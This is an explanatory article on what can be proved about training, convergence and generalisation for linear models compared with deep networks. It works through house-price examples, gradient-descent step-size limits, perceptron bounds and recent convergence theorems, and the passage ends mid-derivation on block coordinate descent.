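# Guarantees and predictability in deep networks and linear models

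## What a guarantee about a trained model says

In machine learning, a guarantee is a proven statement about a model or its training procedure that holds whenever its stated conditions do. Statisticians have many guarantees for linear models, which compute their output as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Under the right conditions, they can prove in advance that training will find the best fit, and can work out how long it will take, how large the error on similar data will be, and what each input contributes. Deep networks, which now dominate image recognition and text generation, pass their inputs through several layers of such sums, with a nonlinear function after each. Most of the proofs for linear models fail for deep networks, need conditions that working networks do not meet, or give limits too loose to use.

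The difference matters to anyone who must vouch for a network before it is deployed. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, by Berner, Grohs and colleagues, lists medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and robotics as fields where a significant level of control and predictability is mandatory.

### A model of house prices

Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression*, a section of an online textbook, offers a simple case. An analyst has a record of past house sales and wants to estimate the price of the next house from its floor area and its age. Her linear model is

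price = w_area × area + w_age × age + b

The numbers w_area, w_age and b are the model's weights. Textbooks call b the bias, but training adjusts it in the same way as the other two. If w_area is 3,000 dollars per square metre, w_age is minus 1,000 dollars per year and b is 50,000 dollars, the model predicts 330,000 dollars for a twenty-year-old house of 100 square metres.

To choose the weights, she needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits the records. The usual choice is the squared error averaged over all sales, so an error of 20,000 dollars adds four times as much to the loss as an error of 10,000. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each weight grows. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the weights and repeatedly moves each one a little way against its gradient. The distance is the gradient multiplied by a step size, or learning rate.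 With millions of sales, the full gradient is slow to compute, so practitioners usually use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of sales at each step.

For the linear model with squared error, the loss is convex: it is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys. A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero, and a global minimum is a setting with the lowest loss the model can reach. On a convex loss, every stationary point is a global minimum. On a non-convex loss, a stationary point may also be a maximum, a local minimum that is not global, or a saddle point, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Plain gradient descent stops at any stationary point because its step size is proportional to the gradient.

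The first layer of a deep network also computes weighted sums of area and age, but it computes several and applies a nonlinear function to each. The next layer takes the results as its inputs. The most popular nonlinear function, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. One unit might compute max(0, age − 30), which is zero for every house under thirty years old and then grows by one a year, so later layers can make age count differently for old houses. Without the nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Dive into Deep Learning notes that the last layer is still a linear model, but its inputs are the outputs of the layer before it. With two intermediate layers of ten units each, the network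 has 151 adjustable numbers, while the linear model has three.

Stacking layers is enough to make the loss non-convex, even without a ReLU. A network with two layers of one unit each, and no ReLU or constants, estimates a house's price as v × u × area. If it is fitted to a single house whose area and price are both 1 in suitable units, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². This is zero at u = v = 1 and at u = v = −1, but ½ at the midpoint, u = v = 0, where the gradient is also zero. The loss therefore has separate valleys and a stationary point that is not a best fit, even though the model can express only what a single weight could.

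### Five questions

Someone who has to answer for a trained model would want to know at least this much:

1. Does training reach the best fit, and how fast?
2. Does a second run give the same model?
3. How large is the error on new data from the same source?
4. What happens on data from elsewhere?
5. Can one read the effect of each input from the model?

Speed belongs in the first question because a proof that training arrives eventually is worth little if "eventually" lies beyond the budget.

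The second arises because gradient descent usually starts at random weights and may train on random batches. On a loss with several valleys, both can determine where training ends. Berner and colleagues illustrate this with a loss that has a false minimum beside the true one, where only some runs find the true one. "The same model" can also mean either the same weights or the same outputs. Suppose the records list floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet. A run that assigns 3,000 dollars to each square metre and nothing to each square foot values every house the same as a run that assigns nothing to each square metre and about 279 dollars to each square foot. When inputs are redundant like this, infinitely many settings of the weights reach the same lowest loss. This is harmless as long as the outputs agree. If two runs agree on past sales but disagree on the next house, testing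 one gives poor evidence about the other.

To estimate the error on new data, the analyst sets some sales aside before training and scores the finished model on these held-out data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains that this works because the model is already fixed when it is scored, so the analyst is only estimating an average. The error on the training sales is no substitute, since the weights depend on those sales. Held-out data also become less reliable with reuse. An analyst who compares fifty models on the same held-out sales and keeps the best has fitted her choice to them, which is why careful analysts use a separate validation set to choose between models.

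Where does the error come from? Berner and colleagues bound the shortfall of a trained model against the best conceivable one by three terms:

shortfall ≤ optimisation error + 2 × generalisation error + approximation error

Approximation error is the error of the best model of the chosen kind. A straight-line formula will misprice homes in a market where the two-hundredth square metre is worth less than the fiftieth, however well the analyst trains it. Optimisation error is the extra loss that remains when training stops short of the minimum. Generalisation error is the largest gap, over all models of that kind, between the error on the training sales and the average error on the source they came from. It counts twice because the gap can arise for both the trained model and the best model of its kind. A richer kind of model lowers the approximation error but makes the generalisation error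 harder to control.

All of this assumes that old and new sales are independent draws from one source. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained and tested on. For example, the city may start building towers of tiny flats, which are rare in the records. Or the land registry may begin to include tax in the recorded price, which changes what the label means. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls this concept shift. After the source changes, we can't conclude anything about the model's error on new sales without a further assumption about how the old data relate to the new. Boston University's course notes *Generalization* give a new sensor, a new year and a new population as everyday examples of distribution shift.

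In the linear model, w_age is the change in the estimated price for one more year of age with area held fixed. It need not match the effect of age on prices in the housing market. Redundant inputs make even the effect on the estimate hard to read from the weights. If area is entered in both square metres and square feet, the weight on square metres could be 3,000, zero, or 6,000 with the same estimates, as long as the weight on square feet compensates (in the last case, it would be minus 279). In a ReLU network, the effect of one more year on the estimate depends on which units output zero, so it can differ from house to house. An input attribution method has to condense those differences into one number per input.

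### Guarantee, prediction and assurance

A theorem can answer some of the five questions, and a trend in past results can suggest answers to others. A person who approves a system relies on more than either. People often treat these as the same thing.

A guarantee's conditions matter as much as its conclusion. Berner and colleagues give a typical guarantee for stochastic gradient descent. It requires a loss that is convex on a ball of radius 1 around the starting weights, random step directions that equal the gradient on average and never exceed length 1, and a step size of 1/√K, where K is the number of steps. Under these conditions, the average of the weights over the run has an expected loss at most 1/√K above the lowest loss in the ball. For ten thousand steps, we therefore know before training that the gap will be at most 0.01. The loss ½(uv − 1)² violates the convexity condition, so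 the theorem doesn't apply to it, though training may still succeed.

Some guarantees don't require knowing how the model works. Suppose the analyst counts an estimate as a failure when it misses the price by more than 10 per cent, and measures the failure rate on 10,000 held-out sales. A bound that Berner and colleagues state, applied to one fixed model, puts the true failure rate within 1.4 percentage points of the measured one, with 95 per cent probability over the draw of those sales. The guarantee applies equally to deep networks and linear models, but only if she fixed the model before looking at those sales, and only for sales from the same source.

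A prediction about a model extends a pattern fitted to past training runs to the next run. (Textbooks also use the word for the model's output, for which "estimate" is safer.) If the error fell by a tenth when the analyst went from 1,000 sales to 2,000, and by another tenth at 4,000, she may predict a further tenth at 8,000. She could well be right, and her figure could be much more precise than anything provable. But she has no list of conditions under which the prediction must hold, so she cannot check beforehand whether the pattern covers the next run.

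*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) in effect defines assurance as grounds for enough confidence that a system will do its job within a stated scope, over its whole life, without unacceptable risk. Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, which consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. If a bank wants to use the price model to value homes for mortgages, its claim might cover existing houses in one city for one year. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), such a claim also specifies the model version and the acceptable risk, and its support can combine formal, statistical, empirical and operational evidence. A theorem about training would be one piece of the bank's evidence, along with the model's score on held-out sales and a record of how its estimates compared with a surveyor's.

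None of these items supports the claim without an argument. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) focuses mainly on cases where claims and evidence are both present but no sound argument connects them, which creates only an appearance of assurance. The bank would have to explain why houses sold last year can represent houses whose owners want a loan, and no theorem about gradient descent is relevant to that explanation.

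### What "convergence" can mean

Much of the theory of training consists of proofs that a method converges, which may mean that the weights settle, the gradient vanishes, the loss reaches its minimum, or the error on new data shrinks. In *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) call convergence strong when the weights themselves approach a limit, and weak when the theorem concerns only the loss or the gradient during training. Even with strong convergence, the weights can settle at a point that does not minimize the loss.

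Weights can settle away from the minimum even when the loss is a perfect bowl. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 1)², which has its minimum at w = 1, and training starts at w = 0 with step sizes of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The steps shrink so fast that the weight settles near 0.42, where the gradient is still far from zero. Sensible step sizes prevent this, but training can still fail on the stacked model from earlier. If that model starts at u = 1 and v = −1 with a small constant step size, both weights and the gradient approach zero, but the loss approaches ½ even though the model could reach a loss of zero.

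The loss can also converge while the weights do not. Suppose the analyst wants to predict whether a house will sell within a month. A common loss for such yes-or-no tasks is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the model's score for the correct answer. If a linear model already classifies every past sale correctly, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss further. Gradient descent with a suitable step size then drives the loss and the gradient towards zero while the weights grow without bound. A theorem about strong convergence has to exclude such runs, and Ibragimov and Jentzen do so by assuming that the weights stay bounded. A milder version occurs when stochastic gradient descent trains the ordinary price model at a constant step size. The weights quickly get close to the minimum and then keep fluctuating around it, at a squared distance roughly proportional to the step size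 divided by the batch size.

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed set of training data. If the linear price model is trained on only three past sales, its three adjustable numbers will normally fit them exactly, whatever the prices were. Training can then converge in every sense above, with a loss of zero, but the estimate for a fourth house may still be far off.

A guarantee about new data can take more than one form. *Online Learning, Stability, and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2011) distinguishes three things that can happen as the data grow: the model approaches the best model, its error approaches the best error, or the gap between its training error and its true error closes. A model that approaches the best model usually also approaches the best error, but for learning methods in general, closing the gap has no straightforward connection to approaching the best error. For example,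 if an analyst ignores her sales records and values every house at 300,000 dollars, her training error will get closer to her error on new sales as she collects more records, but both errors will stay large.

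## A linear regression worked from start to finish

Least squares means choosing a linear model's weights to minimise the squared error on the records. Four house sales are enough to show how it works. To keep the arithmetic short, the analyst leaves out age and measures floor area in tens of square metres above or below 100, so a house of 120 square metres has x = 2.

| Floor area (square metres) | x | Price (thousand dollars) |
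|---|---|---|
| 60 | −4 | 215 |
| 80 | −2 | 260 |
| 120 | 2 | 400 |
| 140 | 4 | 445 |

Her model is price = w × x + b, and her loss is half the average squared error. The half cancels the 2 that comes from differentiating the square, and it doesn't change which w and b minimize the loss.

### The best fit

Write X for the table of inputs, with a row for each sale and a column for each weight (the column for b contains only ones), y for the list of prices and θ for the list of weights. With n sales, the loss is ‖Xθ − y‖²/2n and its gradient is Xᵀ(Xθ − y)/n. The loss is convex, so any weights that make the gradient zero are a best fit. They satisfy

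XᵀXθ = Xᵀy

and if the matrix XᵀX has an inverse, the only solution is

θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

In the example, x averages zero, so we can work out the two weights separately. The best b is the average price, 330. The best w is the sum of x × price divided by the sum of x², which is 1,200/40 = 30, or 3,000 dollars per square metre. The line misses each of the four prices by 5,000 or 10,000 dollars, and no other line has a smaller squared error.

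XᵀX has an inverse exactly when no column of X is a weighted sum of the others. The model that lists area in both square metres and square feet fails this test, so it has no single best fit. Every linear model with more weights than sales also fails it, and its best fits can give different predictions for a new house.

### How fast gradient descent finds it

The formula is enough for two weights. With very many weights, solving the equations takes a lot of computation and gradient descent often takes less, so the speed of gradient descent matters.

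The speed depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. For least squares, the curvature matrix is H = XᵀX/n. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. In the example, the curvature along w is 10, the average of x², and the curvature along b is 1.

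Since Hθ̂ = Xᵀy/n, the gradient at any θ equals H(θ − θ̂). A step of size η subtracts η times this gradient from the weights, so the error after step t + 1 is

θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ = (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ̂)

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with curvature λ, every step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks exactly when this factor lies between −1 and 1, so η must be positive and less than 2/λ. The steepest direction sets the limit for the whole run, and training converges exactly when the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the example, that is 0.2.

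| Step size | Factor for w (curvature 10) | Factor for b (curvature 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | slower error falls a hundredfold in 44 steps |
| 0.182 | −0.82 | 0.82 | both errors fall a hundredfold in 23 steps |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.8 | w jumps between two values for ever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 0.79 | w diverges |

Suppose training starts with both weights at zero. At step size 0.1, w reaches its correct value of 30 in one step, while b starts 330 too low and is still about 3 too low after 44 steps. At step size 0.21, b converges faster, but w goes from 0 to 63, then to −6.3 and 69.9, and after 44 steps it is wrong by nearly two million dollars per ten square metres. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing with curvatures of 20 and 1, where a step size of 0.09 converges and 0.11 diverges.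 The paper calls the largest curvature the sharpness.

The limit of 2 applies to plain gradient descent. Many practitioners use momentum, which adds a fraction β of each move to the next. Cohen and colleagues give the limits for two common versions. With β = 0.9 and a largest curvature of 10, the step size can be up to 0.38 with Polyak's version but only about 0.136 with Nesterov's, which is below the limit of 0.2 without momentum.

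Below the limit, gradient descent on any quadratic loss with a single minimum reaches that minimum from every starting point, as *The Impact of Local Geometry and Batch Size on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) states. Two runs of the price model therefore end with the same weights, whatever random numbers they began with. If the inputs are redundant, however, one of the curvatures is zero and the factor for that direction is 1. Training then never changes that part of the weights, so each run keeps its starting value there.

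The factors also determine the shape of the loss curve. The loss above its minimum is a sum with one term for each curvature λ. Each term is ½λ(1 − ηλ)²ᵗ times the squared starting error in the corresponding direction. *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (2025) uses this sum to prove that, for step sizes up to the limit, the loss never rises and each drop is no larger than the one before. If the loss of a linear regression flattens and then drops sharply at such a step size, we can conclude that the program has a bug.

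H contains no prices, so the analyst can work out the largest safe step size and the number of steps before seeing any prices. She can also find out if she has chosen bad units. If she enters area in plain square metres, without subtracting 100, the best line is the same, but the curvatures for the same four houses become about 11,000 and 0.09. The largest safe step size falls to 0.00018, and reducing the slower error a hundredfold takes about 280,000 steps at the best step size, compared with 23 before.

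### A limit on the number of mistakes

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is a linear model for yes-or-no questions. Its guarantee doesn't depend on curvatures or a well-chosen step size. Suppose the analyst wants to predict whether a house will sell within a month. She labels each past sale +1 if the house sold within a month and −1 if it didn't, and starts with all weights at zero. The model predicts yes when the weighted sum of the inputs is positive. She goes through the sales one at a time, and whenever the model gets one wrong, she multiplies that sale's inputs by its label and adds the result to the weights.

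If some plane separates the two kinds of sale, every sale lies at least γ from it, and no input vector is longer than R, then the perceptron makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many sales it processes. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 100 mistakes.

*Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof of this theorem, which Novikoff published in 1962. Let v be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the separating plane. Each correction moves the weights at least γ further along v, so after M mistakes their length is at least Mγ. A correction happens only when the weights point the wrong way for that sale, so it adds at most R² to their squared length, and after M mistakes their length is at most R√M. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

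The number of inputs doesn't appear in the bound. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* adds that the bound limits the number of passes through the data, because each pass before the last must contain at least one mistake. With at most 100 mistakes, the analyst needs at most 101 passes to reach a plane that classifies every past sale correctly. The plane she reaches depends on the order of the sales, so a second run may give a different model. She also usually can't know γ in advance, because she would need a separating plane to measure it.

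If no plane separates the houses that sold within a month from those that didn't, the perceptron never stops correcting its weights. Take two houses with identical inputs, only one of which sold within a month. The first correction adds the inputs, the next subtracts them, and the weights return to zero and start again. By the perceptron cycling theorem, the weights nevertheless stay within a fixed distance of the origin forever. *Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) points out that the usual warning that the perceptron never converges on such data omits this stronger half of the result. In *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications*, Harks (2026) proves a similar limit for a family of related rules that pick the worst-classified example at each step, even when the choice is off by a bounded amount.

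Bounded weights don't guarantee a good classifier, but the number of mistakes has a limit here too. Mohri and Rostamizadeh compare the perceptron with any fixed plane. For each sale that caused a correction, they measure how far it falls short of the margin γ on that plane, in units of γ, and they add these shortfalls to get a total L. The perceptron makes at most (R/γ + √L)² mistakes, which is 225 when R/γ = 10 and L = 25. L grows with every further pass, so the bound doesn't rule out endless corrections.

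### The error on new houses

Nothing so far has required an assumption about how prices arise. Gradient descent finds the best-fitting line for any four prices, even random ones. To conclude anything about the next house, the analyst has to assume that the true price is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. The analyst also has to assume that the noise averages zero, has the same variance σ² for every house, and is independent from sale to sale.

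The fitted weights then differ from the true ones only because of the noise, and their variances and covariances are the entries of σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. For a house with inputs x, the variance of the estimate is

σ² xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Averaged over the n houses in the records, this equals σ²d/n, where d is the number of weights. This average is the excess error, the amount by which the expected squared error on fresh prices for those houses exceeds that of the true formula. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, and the analyst fits three weights (area, age and the constant) to 300 sales. The excess error is then a hundredth of the noise variance, so her estimates typically differ from the true formula's by 2,000 dollars. Her typical error on a fresh price is about 20,100 dollars, compared with 20,000 for the true formula, so more sales would barely reduce it.

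The figure σ²d/n is exact only for houses with the same inputs as those in the records. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the expected excess error when the new inputs are random draws from the same source as the records. For inputs that follow a normal distribution centred on zero, it is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With 50 weights and 100 examples, σ²d/n is half the noise variance, but the expected excess error on new inputs is slightly more than the noise variance. The two figures are close only when there are many more examples than weights.

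Mourtada also proves that, for any distribution of the inputs, no method has a smaller worst-case excess error than least squares, where the worst case is over all true weights. This worst case is infinite for some distributions. Suppose, for example, that one house in a hundred has a swimming pool and the model has a weight for pools. About 5 per cent of samples of 300 sales will then contain no house with a pool. Those samples give no information about the weight, so no method can limit the expected error without a limit on how much a pool could be worth.

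### Away from the data

For a model with a single input and a constant, the variance of the estimate at a point x₀ becomes

σ² × (1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where x̄ is the average input. The first term is the uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second is the uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further x₀ lies from the data. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 10,000 dollars, the standard error of the estimate is 5,000 dollars at 100 square metres, about 8,100 at 140 and about 32,000 at 300. To get the uncertainty of an actual sale price, she has to add the noise of that sale, which adds 1 inside the bracket.

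Statisticians measure this with leverage, which is how much a house's fitted value moves when its own recorded price rises by one dollar. If the 300-square-metre house were added to the four records, its leverage would be 0.91, so any change in its price would move the line at that point by almost as much. If a 100-square-metre house were added instead, its leverage would be 0.2.

So the analyst gets a warning when she extrapolates, but it covers only noise and is calculated on the assumption that the line continues. Suppose the average price is really 33,000 dollars times the square root of the floor area, so that each extra square metre adds a little less than the last. She has 400 sales, spread evenly between 80 and 120 square metres, with noise of 10,000 dollars. In that range the best line has a slope of about 1,655 dollars per square metre and stays within 1,200 dollars of the curve.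 Her predictions for held-out sales in the same range are typically off by about 10,000 dollars, as they would be if the true relationship were linear. A standard test for curvature would usually fail to detect the curve.

For houses of 400 square metres, the line predicts an average price of about 826,000 dollars with a standard error of 13,000, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 800,000 to 852,000. The true average is 660,000. With 40,000 sales from the same range, the standard error would fall to 1,300 dollars, but the estimate would still be about 166,000 too high. The interval measures how much the line would vary from sample to sample, so more data of the same kind would narrow it without correcting the error.

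Mourtada shows that even when the true relationship is curved, least squares approaches the best line for the distribution the data come from, under moderate conditions on the inputs. The rate is about σ²d/n when there are many more examples than weights. But the best line, and so the weight, then depends on the mix of houses sampled as much as on the market. For houses between 300 and 500 square metres, the best slope would be about 830 dollars per square metre, half the slope for the smaller houses.

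The assumptions about noise can also fail without any sign in the fit. If a cut in mortgage rates raised every price that year by 5,000 dollars, the errors aren't independent, and no number of sales from that year will separate the increase from the constant b. Also, σ²d/n is an average over samples, and Mourtada warns that least squares may do much worse than that on an unlucky sample if a few prices are wildly off, as when someone records a sale between relatives at a token price.

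### When inputs move together

The remaining question is whether the analyst can trust the weights themselves. Suppose she replaces age with the number of rooms, and rescales area and rooms so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If their correlation is r, the variance of each fitted weight is

σ² / (n(1 − r²))

With 100 sales and noise of 20,000 dollars, each weight has a standard error of 2,000 dollars if the inputs are uncorrelated and about 14,200 dollars if their correlation is 0.99. At that correlation, if the true weights are 30,000 for area and 10,000 for rooms, one sample could easily give estimates of 44,000 and −4,000, and another 16,000 and 24,000. An analyst with the first sample might wrongly conclude that extra rooms lower the price.

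In both samples, the two estimated weights sum to 40,000 dollars, and that sum has a standard error of only 2,000 dollars. The two models therefore agree on a house that is one standard deviation above average in both area and rooms. But for a house that is one standard deviation above average in area and one below in rooms, such as a converted warehouse, the first model predicts a price 48,000 dollars above average and the second predicts 8,000 below. The true figure is 20,000 above. Checking each input against its recorded range would not flag this house, because neither its area nor its number of rooms is unusual. The variance formula for the estimate gives a large variance here because it accounts for how the inputs occur together.

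The same weakness slows training. The loss has curvatures 1 + r and 1 − r, here 1.99 and 0.01, with the smaller one along the direction in which one weight rises and the other falls. Because the data vary little in that direction, the loss is nearly flat along it, and gradient descent needs 459 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold, even at the best step size.

A common remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. A penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights raises both curvatures by 0.1, to 2.09 and 0.11, so training is faster and the weights vary less from sample to sample. But the penalty also pulls the weights towards zero and towards each other, whatever their true values are. With true weights of 30,000 and 10,000, the fitted weights would average about 20,000 and 18,000. The analyst would get similar weights from every sample, with the first too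 low and the second too high.

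## What is proved about gradient descent on a deep network

The proofs for least squares rest on two facts: the loss has no separate valleys, and its curvature is the same at every setting of the weights. A deep network's loss has neither property. The smallest example is the stacked model from the first section, whose loss for a single house is

½(uv − 1)²

The loss is lowest along the curve uv = 1. The stationary point at the origin is a saddle point, because moving from there to u = v = 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.49, while moving to u = 0.1, v = −0.1 raises it to 0.51.

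The starting weights determine which of the best fits training reaches. With small steps, training barely changes u² − v², so a run from u = v = 0.5 ends near u = v = 1, and a run from u = 2, v = 0 ends near u = 2.06, v = 0.49, but both models give the same estimates. With small steps, only starts on the line u = −v lead to the saddle point, and random starting weights almost never fall on that line.

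Replacing u and v with matrices gives a deep linear network. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier proofs that training such a network with infinitely small steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point, under suitable assumptions about the sizes of the layers. Curvature matters in real training because the steps have a finite size.

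### Curvature without an upper limit

In the stacked model, the curvature depends on the weights. On the curve of best fits, the largest curvature is u² + v². This is 2 at u = v = 1, about 100 at u = 10, v = 0.1, and about 10,000 at u = 100, v = 0.01.

No step size is therefore safe for every starting point. Near u = v = 1, a step size of 0.1 is well below the limit of 2 divided by the largest curvature, but near u = 10, v = 0.1, the limit is only 0.02. When training starts at u = 10, v = 0.11, right next to a best fit, a step size of 0.1 takes the error uv − 1 from 0.1 to −0.9, 8.1, −68 and then −2,180.

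If the curvature of the loss never exceeds some number B, each step of gradient descent with step size 1/B lowers the loss by at least the squared length of the gradient divided by 2B, even if the loss isn't convex. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the smallest squared gradient length seen in T steps from a starting loss of L₀ is at most 2BL₀/T. This guarantees only that gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point.

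A deep network has no such B, and adding layers makes the curvature grow faster with the weights. In a chain of L layers with one unit each and every weight equal to w, the curvature along any one weight is w^(2L−2). With four layers, doubling the weights multiplies the curvature by 64.

Proofs for very wide networks get around this by showing that the weights stay in a bounded region, where the curvature has an upper limit.

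### A theorem for any width and depth

Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, let the step size shrink as the weights grow instead. Their theorem covers fully connected networks of any width and depth, with any training data and any starting weights. It has three main conditions:

- The activation, which is the nonlinear function after each layer, must be smooth. Tanh, the sigmoid and GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU) qualify. ReLU doesn't, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1.
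- The loss must be a smooth function of the network's output, as the squared error is.
- Each step must use the full gradient rather than an estimate from a random batch.

Write ‖W‖ for the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. For a network with L layers, the step size is

η = 1 / (ρ × (1 + √loss) × (1 + ‖W‖ + ‖W‖² + … + ‖W‖^(2L−2)))

ρ = 2^(2L+3) × L⁵ × d × c

Here d is the width of the widest layer, counting the inputs as a layer, and c combines constants for the size of the inputs, the activation and the loss. The program can compute η before each step from the current weights and loss. The theorem shows that the smallest squared gradient in the first T steps is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/L).

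The proof starts by working through the network layer by layer to bound how fast the gradient can change as the weights move. The bound is a polynomial in ‖W‖ of degree 2L − 2, the same power as in the chain of single units. With the step size above, each step then lowers the loss by at least η/2L times the squared gradient. Adding up all the steps gives

smallest squared gradient ≤ 2L × starting loss / sum of the step sizes

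The gradient must approach zero if the step sizes add up to infinity. Their sum could be finite because the step size shrinks as the weights grow, and training could then stop short, as it did on the bowl in the first section. Mu and Klabjan rule this out by bounding how fast the weights can grow. The weights change only through gradient steps, and large gradients lower the loss, which can fall only by a fixed amount. So ‖W‖^(2L−2) grows no faster than T^((L−1)/L), and the sum of the step sizes therefore grows at least as fast as T^(1/L).

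The weights may still grow forever, in which case the run approaches what Mu and Klabjan call a stationary point at infinity. If the weights stay within a fixed distance of zero, a constant step size is enough and the bound falls as 1/T, as it does when the curvature is limited.

### What the theorem is worth in practice

To make the bound ten times smaller, training needs 10^L times as many steps.

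| Layers | Steps needed for a tenfold smaller bound |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times as many |
| 4 | 10,000 times as many |
| 8 | 100 million times as many |

The step size is a bigger problem. Suppose a four-layer network takes small colour images of 3,072 numbers each as inputs, with ‖W‖ = 50, a loss of 1 and c = 1. Then ρ is about 6.4 × 10⁹, the sum of the powers of ‖W‖ is about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, and the step size is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. If the gradient has length 1, moving the weights a distance of 1 takes about 2 × 10²⁰ steps, or more than six million years at a million steps a second.

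The step size is so small because the proof must cover the worst network with a given ‖W‖. It assumes every layer could stretch its input by a factor of ‖W‖, which is 50 here. If the four layers have equal norms, each norm is 25, and a random 512 × 512 matrix with that norm stretches a typical input by a factor of only about 1.1. A much larger step size may therefore be safe for this network, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

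Mu and Klabjan tested the formula on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They kept the step size's dependence on the weights and the loss but replaced ρ with a tunable number. For a network that starts out guessing among the ten classes, their version gives a first step size of about 0.3. A four-layer network trained faster and more stably with this version than with constant step sizes of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.1. This is evidence that step sizes should shrink as the weights grow. The experiment doesn't test the guarantee, because the steps were more than 10¹⁹ times larger than the theorem allows and the gradients came from random batches of 512 images.

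An experiment tested whether depth itself slows training or whether the exponent 1/L only reflects the method of proof. Deeper networks normally have more weights, so the researchers built networks whose layers all share the same weights, which let them vary depth while keeping the number of weights fixed. Training was slower with more layers, and slowest with eight. The researchers concluded that the slowdown is real for this class of networks. But nobody has proved a matching lower limit, so the best possible rate for ordinary networks is still unknown.

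The two-layer network in this experiment was an exception. Its loss fell quickly at first, then levelled off above the losses of all the deeper networks. When Mu and Klabjan extended the run from 100 passes through the data to 1,000, the loss stayed level while the weights kept growing. They think the run was heading for a stationary point at infinity, whereas the deeper networks seemed to reach global minima. The gradient can vanish in either case, so the theorem could not have shown in advance that the two-layer network would do worse.

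### Adam and random batches

Many practitioners train deep networks with Adam, which adds momentum to gradient descent and scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Ibragimov and Jentzen's theorem, mentioned in the first section, covers Adam and ten other methods, again with full gradients. It assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the activation is analytic, meaning a power series describes it near every point. This includes GELU but not ReLU. The step size at step n must shrink in proportion to n^(−ν), with ν above 3/4 and at most 1.

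Under these conditions the weights approach a stationary point, and the gap between the loss and its limit is at most a constant divided by the sum of n^(−ν) over the steps so far. Even in the best case, making this bound ten times smaller takes more than 10,000 times as many steps, whatever the depth. The theorem doesn't give the constant's value, so an analyst can't use the bound to plan a run, and she usually can't tell in advance whether the weights will stay bounded.

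Random batches make it harder to prove that the weights stay bounded, because a single unlucky batch can push them into a region of high curvature. For deep linear networks, Nguegnang and colleagues add to the loss a penalty that grows steeply with the weights. They prove that stochastic gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps then keeps the weights bounded and approaches the set of stationary points with probability 1. They describe the problem as still open for squared error without the penalty, even though these networks contain no nonlinear functions.

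This penalty changes the answer, as the one in ridge regression does. For the stacked model, the smallest penalty that the theorem allows is a multiple λ of (½(u² + v²))². With λ = 0.05, the new loss is lowest at uv = 0.91, so the model that minimizes it undervalues the house by 9 per cent. The origin remains a stationary point, and the theorem doesn't rule out gradient descent ending there.

### Proofs that reach a best fit

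None of these theorems guarantees a global minimum, and there is a general reason not to expect a theorem that guarantees finding one quickly for every network and every data set. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether its weighted sum exceeds a threshold.

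Linear programming can quickly find weights with which a single unit classifies every training example correctly, if such weights exist. For a network of three units, deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete. A method that always solved this problem in time polynomial in the size of the data would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The hardness comes from the worst data sets, which encode other hard problems, and real data such as house sales may look nothing like them. Still, a theorem that guarantees a best fit in reasonable time has to restrict the network, the data or both.

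Akiyama (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent for Neural Networks Provably Finds Global Minima*, restricts both, and also changes the training method. In the stacked model, if u is fixed, the loss is an ordinary bowl in v. Block coordinate descent exploits this by adjusting one group of variables at a time. It also introduces a separate variable h for the output of the first layer, so the loss becomes

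(vh − 1)² + γ(u − h)²

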